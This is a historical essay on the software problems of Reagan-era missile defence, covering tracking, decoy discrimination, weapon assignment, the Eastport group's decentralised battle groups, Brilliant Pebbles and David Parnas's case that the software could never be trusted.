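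The objects also change as the computers follow them. A track starts with a hot exhaust plume, but the weapon's target is the much colder missile body. After burnout, the computers have to continue the same track with the bus, often using data from a different type of sensor. When the bus releases a warhead or decoy, they use the bus's last predicted path as the new object's provisional track until an infrared sensor can confirm it. One track can become dozens within minutes.

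### Predicting where a target will be

The computers had to use an object's track, the record of where it had been, to predict where it would be when a weapon arrived. In an example from OTA, an interceptor flying at 8 kilometres per second takes 250 seconds to reach a meeting point 2,000 kilometres away. The warhead travels 1,750 kilometres in that time.

A coasting warhead's path is straightforward to predict from two or more accurate positions in three dimensions, because gravity is the only significant force on it. A rising missile's path is much harder to predict because its acceleration changes as each stage burns out and the next one fires. The computers would have to keep tracking the missile after the interceptor had left and send corrections to the interceptor in flight.

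Even a laser has to aim ahead of its target. At 2,000 kilometres, light takes about 13 milliseconds to travel from the target to the satellite and back, and the warhead moves 91 metres in that time. In practice, OTA estimated, 5 to 10 seconds might pass between an observation and the order to fire while the computers processed the data and updated the track, and the warhead could move as much as 70 kilometres in that time.

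### Telling warheads from decoys

For discrimination, the computers would use all the sensor measurements of an object to classify it as a warhead or something harmless. One clue is the recoil of the bus, which may be greater when it pushes away a heavy warhead than when it releases a light decoy. Dust in an object's path also slows a light object more than a heavy one, as the atmosphere does later. Infrared sensors can compare how objects give off heat.

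In its published summary of April 1984, the Fletcher panel was optimistic about combining such clues, arguing that an attacker might defeat any one sensor but would find it very difficult to defeat several at once. That approach gives the computers more to do, because they have to combine different kinds of measurement for every object. OTA was more doubtful. It expected that decoys available by 2000 to 2005 would make discrimination very difficult for sensors that only observe, and it thought the task would probably require general-purpose computers faster than any that existed in 1988.

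When decoys greatly outnumber warheads, even a small error rate wastes many interceptors. Suppose 5,000 warheads arrive among 200,000 decoys. If the computers mistake 1 percent of the decoys for warheads, the defence wastes 2,000 interceptors. If they mistake 5 percent, it wastes 10,000, twice as many as it needs for the warheads. A stricter test would save interceptors but let more warheads through.

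The Fletcher panel preferred to accept false alarms and wanted the defence to follow every credible object from release to destruction or impact, even if many turned out to be decoys. It also hoped for interceptors cheap enough to fire at objects the computers could not classify. With such interceptors, the defence could tolerate more mistakes in telling warheads from decoys, but it would have to track and assign weapons to more objects.

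### Assigning weapons to targets

The assignment program has to produce a firing plan from a list of targets, a list of weapons within range, and an estimate of each weapon's chance of destroying each target. An invented example shows why it should consider all the weapons together. The numbers are the probabilities that each interceptor would destroy each missile.

| | Missile 1 | Missile 2 | Missile 3 |
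|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Interceptor B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Interceptor C | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If each interceptor targets the missile it is most likely to hit, all three go after missile 1. If their misses are independent, the chance that they all miss is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.006, so missile 1 is almost certain to be hit. But the other two missiles escape, and the expected number destroyed is only 0.994.

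A simple improvement is to forbid double shots and let the interceptors choose targets in turn. A takes missile 1, B takes missile 2, and C takes missile 3. The expected number destroyed rises to 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.9.

The best plan sends A to missile 2, B to missile 1 and C to missile 3, for an expected total of 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.2. Sending A to missile 2 lowers its chance of success by 0.1, but this frees missile 1 for B, whose chance rises by 0.4. No single interceptor's row of the table contains enough information to find this plan.

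There are only six ways to assign three interceptors to three missiles, one each, but more than 3.6 million ways to assign ten to ten. Mathematicians already had methods for finding the best one-to-one plan without trying every possibility, but in a real battle several weapons might fire at one target, some targets would matter more than others, and an interceptor used now would be unavailable later. The Fletcher panel's summary therefore called for programs that would project the course of the battle and revise the plan after every significant change.

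Joint planning also requires the computers to share information. The Eastport group preferred a looser design that would waste some shots but need less communication.

In estimating what space-based interceptors could do, OTA assumed that the battle manager correctly predicted where every missile and interceptor would be at burnout and always assigned the interceptors correctly. Even with these assumptions, OTA estimated that 4,100 interceptors in orbit by 1998 could stop at most 2,500 of 10,000 warheads before midcourse. Mistakes in tracking or assignment would lower that figure.

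### Judging the shot and passing on the survivors

After each shot, the computers have to decide whether to remove the target from the active list. If they remove a live warhead, no later weapon will fire at it. If they keep a dead one, the defence may waste another interceptor.

The Fletcher panel's summary proposed using laser images to check for damage. That could work well after a collision, which would break the target apart, although the fragments would add to the clutter. It would work less well after a particle-beam attack, which is meant to destroy a warhead's internal components. The shell might stay intact and on the same course, so an image could show no change.

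Any surviving warhead would eventually leave one sensor's field of view and enter another's, and the computers would have to match the new sighting to the old track. In the terminal phase, a computer on the ground would compare tracks sent from space with what its own radar detected. If they matched, the radar could continue the track. Otherwise the terminal layer would have to find, track and classify the object from the beginning, with very little time left.

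The earlier layers would also have to report known decoys and wreckage, so that the last layer did not fire at them. Running the midcourse and terminal programs together on one computer would avoid this exchange. But the two phases use different sensors and weapons, and OTA thought combining the programs would probably make the software more complicated.

### The Fletcher panel's shared file

The Fletcher panel's Volume V, written by a group under the engineer Brockway McMillan, organised all these tasks around a common file of tracked objects. Sensors would first filter their raw readings to reduce the volume. Programs would then enter every object that they could not readily reject as harmless. According to the panel's summary, each entry would contain the object's size, the data needed to calculate its orbit and its position at any moment, and any evidence about its identity and the threat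 it posed. The file would represent the entire battle, and the assignment program would work from it.

Sending the file from one place to another was feasible. Volume V assumed 30,000 tracks of 200 bits each, or 6 million bits. A link carrying 10 million bits per second could send the whole file in 0.6 seconds. Ten times as many tracks would need a link ten times as fast, and both the panel and OTA thought existing technology could provide that too. Filling the file correctly was the harder problem, because every later calculation would start from its entries. If the file listed a warhead as a decoy, the assignment program would have no basis for assigning a weapon to it.

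In the arrangement that Volume V considered almost perfect, many platforms would each carry a copy of the same battle manager. The panel added that this might be very expensive and that cheaper designs might work just as well.

Volume V also warned that engineers should design the battle-management software together with the rest of the defence, not add it after designing the weapons. For example, reports are easier to merge into tracks if a satellite measures distance as well as direction. If the satellite's designers leave out the instrument that measures distance, the programmers have to make up for it. Software experts whom OTA consulted in January 1987 similarly said that when specially built computers would perform better but make the software harder to write, designers should usually favour simpler software.

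The same experts all agreed that programmers should not begin until they had a clear statement of what the system was to do. Phased deployment made this difficult. To design Phase One software that could grow into the later phases, programmers would need to know how the defence would change, but the weapons for those phases were still unproven.

### How large the computing task was

The main estimates came from the Fletcher panel, SDIO and OTA:

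| | Fletcher panel, 1983–84 | SDIO, 1987 | OTA, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to track | 30,000, or 300,000 in a heavier case | No figure in its table of computing needs | Perhaps a million |
| Speed of each general-purpose computer in space, in instructions per second | No figure in its summary | 10–50 million at first, 50–150 million later | Existing estimates uncertain by at least a factor of 10 |
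| Size of the software | About 10 million lines | First system: 5 million lines in space, 3 million on the ground | Existing estimates from 2 to 30 times the largest system then in use |

The numbers of objects differ mainly because of decoys. The heaviest attack the Fletcher panel considered involved more than 3,000 missiles and over 30,000 warheads, so a file with 30,000 tracks would barely hold the warheads. One hundred decoys per missile would add 300,000 objects. The total in midcourse also depends on how many missiles the boost layer has destroyed and how many objects the sensors can reject immediately.

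Estimates of the computing speed required differ partly because they cover different tasks. SDIO's figures in the table are for general-purpose computers, which would assess the battle and direct the weapons. Processing raw sensor data is more repetitive and suits specially built machines. OTA cited an estimate that it could require as many as 50 billion operations per second. No one could precisely estimate the speed needed for either task before SDIO had chosen a design and the methods its programs would use.

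The fastest computers qualified for use in space managed about 1 million instructions per second, and SDIO's first system needed machines 10 to 50 times as fast. OTA did not regard this as a fundamental obstacle. General-purpose computers had been getting three to four times faster every two years, and at that pace a fifty-fold gain would take about six or seven years. However, the fast space computers of the time were not protected against the radiation of a nuclear battle. A burst of particles can change a single digit in a computer's memory, and the machine may then continue with the wrong number. OTA expected sufficiently powerful processors within about ten years but thought that protecting them would take special development programmes.

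Program size was harder to estimate. SDIO's two figures for the first system add up to 8 million lines, close to the Fletcher panel's estimate. For the later system, SDIO estimated 5 to 10 million lines in space and 5 million on the ground. By comparison, the software of Aegis, the Navy's ship-defence system, had about 2 million instructions, and the larger Defense Department systems had up to 3 million lines.

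Barry Boehm, who had devised the most widely used method of estimating software costs, told OTA that the estimates he knew of could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The number of lines also varies with the programming language and the skill of the programmers. Some engineers thought a good design could keep the software no larger than the biggest systems already in use, but OTA found that none of the designs proposed for the later phases seemed likely to do so.

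The number of lines is also a poor measure of difficulty, since a long program can be simpler than a short one. Volume V concluded that writing, testing and maintaining the software would be more complex and difficult than in any earlier project, civil or military.

### The part planned for artificial intelligence

Most battle-management tasks called for ordinary algorithms, which are precise series of steps for solving a problem, such as calculating a warhead's path from its earlier positions. Engineers can check the calculated path against the laws of motion or a real flight. They can check a program that assigns weapons to targets by working out whether another plan would be expected to destroy more targets.

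In the 1980s, much of the interest in military artificial intelligence centred on expert systems. The Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) defined these as programs that can match a human expert on a particular kind of problem. Engineers interview the expert, turn the answers into facts and rules, and store them in a "knowledge base" separate from the program that applies them. They can then add or change a rule without rewriting the whole program.

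OTA gave an example of a rule that could appear in either a conventional program or an expert system: if three or more missiles rise within a minute, launch interceptors when the fourth appears. A conventional program would include it as one step in a fixed procedure, while an expert system would store it among hundreds or thousands of rules and select those that applied. An expert system still runs algorithms, but its answers depend on rules taken from human judgement, and there may be no formula to show whether those rules are right. Expert systems were therefore a natural candidate for the less mathematical parts of the battle, such as inferring the attacker's intentions or choosing a strategy.

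DARPA began its Strategic Computing programme in 1983 to develop machine intelligence and the faster computers it would need. It organised the research around three applications: a self-driving land vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots, and a system for planning battles at sea and in the air. The battle-planning system was the closest to SDI's needs, although planning a naval battle generally allows much more time than stopping a missile attack.

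The Defense Science Board report came from a task force under Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist who had helped create one of the first expert systems. The group listed seven promising military uses of the new computing: battle management, ballistic missile defence, war simulation, electronic warfare, autonomous vehicles, the pilot's assistant and logistics. Its members disagreed about how soon such systems would be ready, and some worried that their report might wrongly influence what the Pentagon bought over the next decade.

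The task force also described how far the technology was from ready for combat. A typical laboratory demonstration used about 100 rules and could take a day to respond. A system on which lives depended might need 10,000 rules and have to respond within a second. Faster computers could help with response time, but people would still have to find the rules, and the task force warned that finding them might cost more than all the hardware and other programming combined.

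Missile defence was also difficult because nobody had ever fought such a battle. Engineers could interview radar operators and air-defence officers, but no expert had experienced a mass nuclear attack on a defence in space. David Parnas, a software engineer who became one of SDI's best-known critics, also objected that programs built from rules of thumb were too unpredictable to trust.

From the start of the programme to June 1987, SDIO spent or committed about $276 million on battle management, including contracts it expected to sign soon. According to OTA, 42 percent went to experimental systems, mostly simulations and studies of possible designs, 17 percent to processors and 12 percent to software engineering. Algorithms for tasks such as discrimination, assigning weapons and handing over tracks received 9 percent, or $25.3 million. The spending had no separate item for artificial intelligence.

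Some of this money may have paid for work on expert systems, and the total excludes DARPA's spending on joint projects. SDIO also included Common Lisp, a language popular with artificial-intelligence researchers, in its software plans. But its table of computing needs named Strategic Computing only as a source of faster general-purpose computers.

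## Central control, loose coordination and autonomous interceptors

Much of the difficulty of battle management came from trying to run the whole defence as a single system, with every sensor feeding a common file of tracks and every weapon taking its target from a common plan. The strongest technical reply to the software critics was to let satellites fight mostly on their own, so that their programs could be simpler and a mistake in one might not affect the others. The Eastport Study Group made this argument to SDIO in December 1985. Two years later, physicists at a nuclear weapons laboratory proposed a much more extreme version of this approach, called Brilliant Pebbles.

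### What the Eastport group objected to

Early in 1985, SDIO paid for ten contractor studies of how to lay out the defence. The Eastport group reviewed some of them and thought none of those designs was feasible. The contractors had begun with the sensors and weapons and left the battle-management software until last. They expected the software to be less than 5 percent of the total cost, so they assumed it could not affect the design much. They had also copied the shared track file from the Fletcher panel's Volume V, which warned that it was not a design manual. Volume V also raised the question of how well computers could assign weapons using only local data, but the contractors did not take it up.

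The group thought cost was a poor guide to difficulty, because a program could cost little compared with thousands of rockets and still be the part that nobody could get to work. It judged that the structure of the defence mattered much more to the feasibility of the software than the choice of programming technique did, and it did not expect better programming methods to make up for a bad design. It therefore wanted SDIO to choose a structure that made the software easy to develop, even if the defence then needed more weapons.

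The group disagreed with the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, which had written that a defence would need to respond "as a single organism", coordinating perhaps millions of actions to the millisecond. It pointed out that an army does not pass each soldier's actions through the commander-in-chief. A bank needs one consistent record of every account, because losing even the smallest transaction makes the record wrong, but a missile defence can lose track of an object and keep working.

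### Battle groups

The group proposed a hierarchy modelled on a military chain of command. Neighbouring satellites, some with sensors and some with weapons, would form a "battle group" that tracked the missiles within its reach, chose targets and fired. It would send only a summary to the level above. Higher levels would send down general orders, and the computers at each level would work out the details. Because satellites in different orbits drift apart, each battle group's membership would keep changing.

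This works because radio signals are much faster than missiles. A signal crosses 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, and in that time a missile travelling at 7 kilometres per second moves 7 metres. Satellites 300 kilometres apart could exchange sightings about every 10 milliseconds. The commander's picture of the whole battle would take longer to assemble, and the group expected it to change no more than about once a second. But a satellite has no immediate need for details of fighting beyond the range of its weapons.

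The group did not want to abolish coordination. It went through the main tasks and asked how much each one needed:

| Task | Coordination the group wanted |
|---|---|
| Central command, including permission to fire | Tight, across the whole defence |
| Combining sightings of one object from several sensors | Tight, but only among nearby satellites |
| Choosing midcourse targets so that no one area faces too many warheads | Loose: useful when available, with more time to work it out |
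| Preventing two satellites from firing at the same rising missile | Little or none |

The midcourse task was an exception. Adaptive preferential defence, which SDIO later relied on to save a useful share of American targets, requires knowing where warheads from the whole attack will land, and no local battle group could work that out by itself. The group thought this coordination valuable enough to keep, but conceded that engineers could test the coordination software only by simulation. The group's design would therefore simplify the boost layer much more than the midcourse layer.

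It expected large benefits for the rest of the system. Engineers could test one battle group at a time and infer how the whole system would perform, much as the Air Force judges its full missile force by testing individual missiles. They could add satellites without rewriting everything else. If a nearby nuclear explosion wiped a satellite's memory, the satellite could rebuild its tracks from new sightings while the others continued to fight.

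The group argued that independent battle groups need not escape human control, because engineers could make it just as hard for one battle group to get permission to fire as for the whole defence. A commander might also gain some flexibility by arming only a few battle groups against a small attack.

### How few satellites could join the battle

The group supported its case with a calculation of how much of the orbiting force could take part in the boost phase. It assumed that a weapon in low orbit could reach about 2,000 kilometres. If *r* is the weapon's range and *R* is the Earth's radius, then the fraction of the Earth's surface within reach of one satellite is roughly

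πr² / 4πR² = (r / 2R)² = (2,000 / 12,742)² ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5 percent. The satellites have to cover the whole Earth more or less evenly, because they cannot hover over the Soviet Union. So if every missile rose from the same place, only about 2.5 percent of the weapons could fire at them. In a fleet of 400 satellites, that is 10.

Soviet missile fields were more spread out than that. For a launch area of 1,000 by 2,000 kilometres, the group estimated that about 10 percent of the force could take part, or 40 satellites out of 400. This looks a little generous, because the area within 2,000 kilometres of such a rectangle is about 27 million square kilometres, or 5 percent of the Earth's surface. Satellites that moved into range while the missiles were still burning would account for part of the difference. In midcourse, when the warheads spread out and there is more time, 30 to 40 percent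 of the orbiting weapons took part in the group's simulations.

These percentages favour the attacker, who can launch from a small area and leave most of the defence out of range. They also support the case for simpler software, because a program that coordinated all 400 satellites during the boost phase would do most of its work on satellites with no targets in range.

The group did not settle how many weapons to put on each satellite. It asked whether SDIO should build 400 platforms of 10,000 kilograms each or 40,000 of 100 kilograms each, with the same total weight. It leaned towards many small ones because they would be closer to their targets on average and harder to destroy as a group, but it could not find a good numerical argument either way.

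### How many shots would go to waste

If satellites choose their targets independently, two may fire at the same missile while another missile escapes. The group ran a preliminary analysis and some simulations of satellites that chose their boost-phase targets from their own sensor data. These satellites needed only about 20 percent more shots than a perfectly coordinated system to destroy the same number of missiles.

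Weapons that choose targets without coordination need surprisingly few extra shots. Suppose *N* weapons each fire once at one of *N* missiles, chosen at random without knowledge of the other choices. The chance that no weapon picks a particular missile is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is close to 0.37 when *N* is large, so about 63 percent of the missiles would get at least one shot. With perfect coordination, covering the same number of missiles would take 0.63*N* shots, so random choice uses 58 percent more.

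Part of the explanation may be the number of shots. Here is the same calculation for 1,000 missiles, with every shot a hit:

| Shots fired at random | Different missiles hit | Extra shots compared with perfect coordination |
|---|---|---|
| 375 | 313 | 20% |
| 700 | 504 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 632 | 58% |
| 2,000 | 865 | 131% |

If missiles greatly outnumber shots, satellites rarely pick the same missile, and even choosing targets at random wastes only about 20 percent of the shots. Random choice becomes very wasteful when the defence tries to hit nearly every missile, so it would be less of a problem for a modest defence of the kind planned for Phase One than for the near-perfect shield that Reagan's speech had led people to expect.

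The satellites would not choose targets at random. Two satellites choosing at random between two missiles would pick the same one half the time. If the satellites are in different places and each fires at the nearest missile, they may well pick different ones without communicating. This works less well if the missiles rise from one small area, since the same missile may then be nearest to several satellites.

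A second shot at the same missile also has some value if the first might miss. With a 70 percent chance of a hit, *N* random shots at *N* missiles would destroy about 50 percent of them. With perfect coordination, 0.72*N* shots would destroy as many, so random fire needs 39 percent more shots, compared with 58 percent more when every shot hits.

The group's 20 percent is thus plausible for some battles, but designers could not apply it to every attack. It could also be expensive, since a force of 4,000 interceptors would need 800 more. By the group's account, weapons and sensors made up so much of the cost that a fifth more weapons might cost more than all the software. The group accepted that expense, warning that using cleverer programs to save on hardware could give the United States a "cheaper" system that did not work.

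### Objections to loose coordination

Satellites that run the same program can fail together even if they don't communicate with each other. Suppose each of ten battle groups has a one-in-ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion, but if the failure comes from an error in a program they all run, the chance is one in ten.

The Eastport group proposed that different manufacturers build different battle groups, each with its own hardware and software, so that an error in one would probably not appear in the others. This would help, but it would mean paying for several versions of a very difficult program. The versions would still need common rules for exchanging messages, identifying targets and receiving permission to fire, and a mistake in those rules could affect every satellite.

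Separate programmers may also make the same mistakes. The group raised this concern about a related technique, in which several teams write a program to the same specification and the computer compares the programs' answers. It wanted SDIO to study how often the teams made the same errors, because frequent overlap would count against the technique. Frequent overlap would also weaken the case for relying on different manufacturers.

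The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) raised a more practical difficulty. As targets cross the sky, battle groups must either hand over their tracks, which brings back some of the coordination the design was meant to remove, or find and identify every object from scratch, which takes time and makes each group's program do more. OTA did not consider central control an easy solution, because a single battle manager would have to track every target and the defence could not survive the loss of that manager.

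The layers depend on one another even when they exchange no messages. OTA pointed out that poor performance early in the battle would let more warheads through and could overload the later layers. Testing one battle group against a manageable number of targets would not show how it would cope after its neighbours had failed. Engineers would also have to test the parts under that heavier load before they could infer how the whole system would perform.

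David Parnas, who had resigned from the Eastport panel in a wider dispute over whether anyone could trust the software, also rejected loose coordination. He argued that satellites would need one another's data to track targets accurately and tell warheads from decoys. He also argued that each battle station would have to perform the functions of the whole system, which would make its program nearly as hard to write and trust as a program for the whole system. He thought stations could also interfere with one another, for example if debris from one station's hit confused another's sensors.

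His objection is strongest for midcourse, where discrimination is hard and one sensor may not be enough. It is weaker for the boost phase, where the targets are bright and relatively few and decoys have not yet separated from the missile. A satellite could plausibly be useful there with only its own sensors, though it would probably be less accurate than with data from its neighbours.

### The Heritage Foundation's case

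By 1989 supporters of SDI were using the Eastport argument in public. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), by the defence consultant Robert Jarrell, claimed that most critics had attacked the wrong system. Jarrell wrote that they assumed one large program would run on a central computer on the ground, when SDIO had already adopted a decentralised design. He argued that a centralised network could fail like a string of Christmas lights in which one dead bulb darkens the rest, whereas damage or an error in a decentralised network would stay local.

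This was not quite fair to OTA, whose review was Jarrell's main target. OTA had written that the defence would not be monolithic and that most designs assigned different phases of the battle to different battle managers. Its doubts about the software did not depend on the defence having one central computer.

Jarrell also applied the Eastport group's figure too broadly. The group had estimated that uncoordinated fire would require 20 percent more shots in the boost phase, and had kept some coordination for midcourse. Jarrell claimed that a completely decentralised defence would need only 20 percent more weapons than a perfectly coordinated one, without mentioning the phase.

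His argument that smaller programs would be easier to write and correct was stronger. SDIO estimated that a decentralised defence would need 20 to 40 million lines of software, including 4 to 6 million for battle management. The George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that supported SDI, thought that the boost layer would need well under 2 million lines and that no single package would exceed 100,000. Some critics had spoken of 100 million lines for the whole defence.

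Comparisons with existing systems were much less reliable. Jarrell reported that the Navy's Aegis system used about 16 million lines of code, while OTA put the figure at about 2 million instructions. Even allowing for different ways of counting, the eightfold gap makes it hard to use Aegis as proof that engineers had already built something of similar size.

His best example was Delta 180, an SDIO experiment of September 1986 in which a spacecraft tracked a rocket, manoeuvred towards it and destroyed it by collision. Programmers wrote about a million lines of software for it in six months, and according to Jarrell it worked perfectly the first time. This showed that a large program could handle a difficult interception on its first attempt, but the test was planned and had only one target, so the software did not have to divide hundreds of missiles among many interceptors.

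### Where Brilliant Pebbles came from

In SDIO's original plan for Phase One, each carrier satellite held about ten interceptors, so a single Soviet anti-satellite weapon could destroy all ten. In 1987 Lowell Wood and Edward Teller of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory, proposed eliminating the carriers. Each interceptor would orbit alone, so the Soviet Union would have to destroy each one separately. Each would have its own sensors and a computer powerful enough to conduct its part of the battle.

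The name "Brilliant Pebbles" was a play on "smart rocks", an earlier term for homing interceptors. Progress in electronics made the idea seem possible. Gregory Canavan, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had pointed out that microprocessors were approaching the power of older supercomputers. According to the Heritage Foundation, the computer aboard each pebble was to match a Cray-1, one of the fastest machines of the late 1970s.

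Wood calculated early on that the system would need about 7,000 pebbles in orbit, which would keep about 700, or 10 percent, over the Soviet Union at any moment. The Eastport group had estimated the same percentage for a large launch area. If each of those 700 could reach any of the 1,400 Soviet land-based missiles, chose one at random, and never missed, they would hit about 551 different missiles. With perfect coordination, 551 pebbles could hit that many, so random choice would take about 27 percent more pebbles. Real pebbles could reach only some of the missiles and would sometimes miss, but this estimate suggests that pebbles choosing the same targets would not, by itself, have made the scheme unworkable.

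### How a pebble would work

By 1990 the plan called for several thousand pebbles. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *1990 Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* described an interceptor inside a protective shell, or "life jacket", that would supply power, keep the infrared sensor cold, control the temperature and hold the pebble roughly steady. The life jacket would also handle communications at 60 gigahertz. Oxygen in the air strongly absorbs radio waves at that frequency, so the link would be hard to jam from the ground.

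Once a commander had released the weapons, a pebble's sensors would search for the exhaust plumes of rising missiles. Its computer would work out which missiles it could reach, pick one and predict a meeting point. The pebble would then shed its life jacket and fire a rocket stage that dropped away when empty. Its computer could divide the available thrust between going faster and moving sideways to correct its course if the missile moved unexpectedly. The pebble carried no explosive because a collision at several kilometres per second would be enough to destroy the missile.

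Near the end, the pebble would have to switch its aim from the plume to the missile's body. Engineers had tested this on the ground for an earlier space-based interceptor, using a vehicle that hovered on its own thrusters. *Ballistic Missile Defense*, an Air Force history, reports that hover tests showed the homing sensor could lock on to a plume and then shift to the rocket's body. It calls this a critical requirement that no one had previously met. The test vehicle became the basis for later work on Brilliant Pebbles.

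A pebble could pursue its target without instructions, but the Heritage Foundation wrote that a commander would first have to authorise the defence to open fire and could override the computers to shut it down. Two separate communications channels would carry messages, one through a relay satellite and the other from pebble to pebble. A ground control centre would check the pebbles' health and operate their basic functions in peacetime.

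The pebbles would select targets with very little central control, though only central command could release them to act. This fitted the Eastport group's list of tasks, but autonomy could not remove the dependence on a release order. Thousands of working pebbles would do nothing if the order never arrived, and a fault that sent it by mistake could activate them all at once. An order to stop would come too late for any pebble that had already burned its fuel. In 1990 SDIO was still building an experimental command centre to study how people should confirm an attack, choose a response and control the weapons.

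Private estimates put the software for the whole system at about 700,000 lines, with 100,000 to 200,000 aboard each pebble. Because each pebble was autonomous, engineers could test it as a complete unit, which was much of what the Eastport group had wanted. But thousands of pebbles would run the same program, so a mistake in how it recognised a plume, for instance, could make them all miss the same kind of missile. Making the pebbles diverse would have required SDIO to buy several independently written versions, which would have sacrificed some of the savings from mass production.

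The pebbles were also meant mainly for the part of the battle that was easiest to decentralise, attacking missiles during boost and the vehicles that released the warheads. Ground-based interceptors would still deal with the warheads that got through. In the 1990 plan, a command centre on the ground would separate those warheads from decoys and pass the targets to the interceptors, so the hardest discrimination stayed under central control.

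### Reviews, tests and cancellation

Two outside groups reviewed Brilliant Pebbles for the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) in the summer of 1989: the Defense Science Board and JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government. Both recommended further research. They asked for improvements but found no technical "showstoppers", in the words of the Defense Secretary's letter to Congress. Other teams looked for Soviet countermeasures and checked the costs. SDIO presented all this as strong support. The findings did strongly support continuing the research, but they were much weaker evidence that thousands of pebbles would work together in a war.

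Cost estimates rose as the design became more realistic. Wood had hoped to build pebbles for about $100,000 each, or $10 billion for 100,000 of them before launch costs. By the end of 1988 estimates ran from $500,000 to $1.5 million each. In 1990 the Defense Department still expected that using Brilliant Pebbles as the space layer would reduce the cost of Phase One from $69 billion to about $55 billion. The $55 billion also covered the ground-based interceptors, sensors and command centres.

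Part of the saving came from sensors, because each pebble could find its own targets and SDIO had less need for separate satellites to guide its weapons. According to *Ballistic Missile Defense*, SDIO handed its planned launch-detection satellites to the Air Force, which wanted them for early warning and did not need such precise targeting data.

None of the three flight tests achieved an interception. In August 1990 an explosive bolt fired too early and spoiled the first one. In April 1991 the test vehicle failed to find its target, and its gyroscopes performed poorly. In October 1992 the booster broke up soon after launch and the range safety officer destroyed it, so that flight revealed little about the pebble. None of the tests involved several pebbles dividing up a group of targets.

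By then the programme was also losing its political support. In 1991 the Bush administration switched to defending against limited attacks and cut the planned number of pebbles to between 750 and 1,000. Congress left them out of the first system it wanted to deploy, and late in 1992 SDIO moved them back to research. The Clinton administration cut their budget again in 1993, and that December the acting deputy director of SDIO's successor ordered work to stop. The Air Force history dates the termination to 1994 and attributes it to a lack of funding. In 2025 the Pentagon returned to orbital interceptors as part of Golden Dome.

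## Whether the software could be trusted

SDI would depend on programs that nobody could test in a real nuclear attack, whether one centre ran the battle or thousands of interceptors acted independently. On 28 June 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from SDIO's panel on computing for battle management, later called the Eastport group, because he thought the United States could never have good reason to trust those programs. He thought they might work the first time, but that nobody could know this beforehand.

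### The resignation

Parnas taught at the University of Victoria in British Columbia and consulted for the US Navy. He had worked with the American military since 1971, according to the interview *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987). SDIO appointed him to the panel in early June 1985. Mohr (1985) reported in the New York Times article *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* that SDIO had asked nine scientists to serve at $1,000 a day. Parnas attended one meeting and left the panel.

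David Parnas's resignation letter survives among National Security Council papers in the Reagan Library's *CHRON September 1985 (3)* (1985). He wrote that the systems SDIO was considering could not attain its goals and that SDIO would waste most of the money. He said his reasons were not political and that, unlike many academic critics of SDI, he had never objected to defence work. He based his conclusions on more than 20 years of research, including over eight on software for military aircraft.

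The wording of Parnas's letter is stronger than a claim about trust, which helps explain why many people took him to be saying that the software could not work. The two claims are consistent because Parnas counted confidence as part of the goal. Reagan had asked for a way to make nuclear missiles obsolete, and Parnas thought a country could treat them as obsolete only if it had "extremely high confidence" in the software meant to stop them.

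He predicted that SDIO would easily find experts to disagree with him, because the programme offered a "pot of gold" and puzzles that were fun to work on, both of which he admitted to liking. On 2 July he sent copies to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, and National Security Council staff had them by September.

Commander James Offutt, SDIO's deputy director for battle management, conceded to Mohr that it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would not be reliable enough. He said SDIO had asked Parnas and the others to look for better ones, and he was convinced that engineers could test the system realistically by simulation. SDIO therefore shared Parnas's doubts about the programming methods of 1985 but disagreed with him about what research could add.

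Parnas enclosed eight short essays with his letter. *American Scientist* published them, and a computing journal reprinted them that December as Parnas (1985), *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. Seven dealt with software, and in the eighth he argued that SDIO was an inefficient way to fund research, even for people who wanted only the useful by-products.

### Why tests miss faults

An engineer who loads a bridge with 10 tonnes and then with 20 can be fairly sure how it will behave under 15. Small changes in the load cause small changes in the strain, so a few tests cover all the cases in between. Parnas thought this continuity was the main reason older branches of engineering produced more reliable products than software engineering.

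A small change in a program's input can cause a large change in its behaviour. Suppose a program counts the objects it is tracking in a common type of memory cell that holds numbers up to 32,767. It may handle 32,767 objects perfectly, but when one more appears, the count jumps to −32,768. The Fletcher panel's basic case had 30,000 objects, so a test at the full planned load would not reveal the fault.

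Testers could make up for this if there were few enough cases to try them all. But a program that depends on 50 yes-or-no conditions has 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about 36 years. With ten more conditions, it would take more than 36,000 years.

Computer chips also have enormous numbers of states, but they consist largely of many copies of a few small circuits, and engineers can test one copy completely. Programmers seldom have reason to write software so repetitively.

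In practice, nobody tests a large program by trying every combination, and a good structure can greatly reduce the work. If programmers could divide the 50 conditions among five modules of ten, and no module affected any other, then 5 × 2¹⁰, or 5,120, tests would be enough. Parnas had helped develop the methods for dividing programs this way and agreed that they were useful, but he objected that the modules of a real system affect one another in more ways than a person can keep in mind. The Eastport group's proposal for loosely coordinated battle groups in effect relied on designers being able to keep those effects small.

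### Six features of the SDI software

All large programs have these problems, but people still rely on many of these programs. In his second essay, Parnas therefore listed six features that would make SDI's software harder to trust than other software.

Programmers did not know the characteristics of the enemy missiles and decoys, but they had to make assumptions about them to decide how a program would recognise a target, how often it would take a reading and what it would filter out as noise. The Soviet Union could change some of those characteristics on the day of the battle.

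No one could predict which of the network's satellites and radio links would survive an attack, either. Engineers can write programs that keep working when parts of a system fail, but Parnas had seen this succeed only when past experience showed which failures were likely, the failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. He thought SDI met none of these conditions. This was too sweeping, since the Eastport group planned for spare weapons and wanted different manufacturers to write different programs. But he was right that past failures would be a poor guide to the damage an attack would do.

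Nobody could test the whole system realistically before a war. Crews test even minor changes to a military aircraft's software on the ground and then in flights that come close to battle conditions, but faults still appear in combat.

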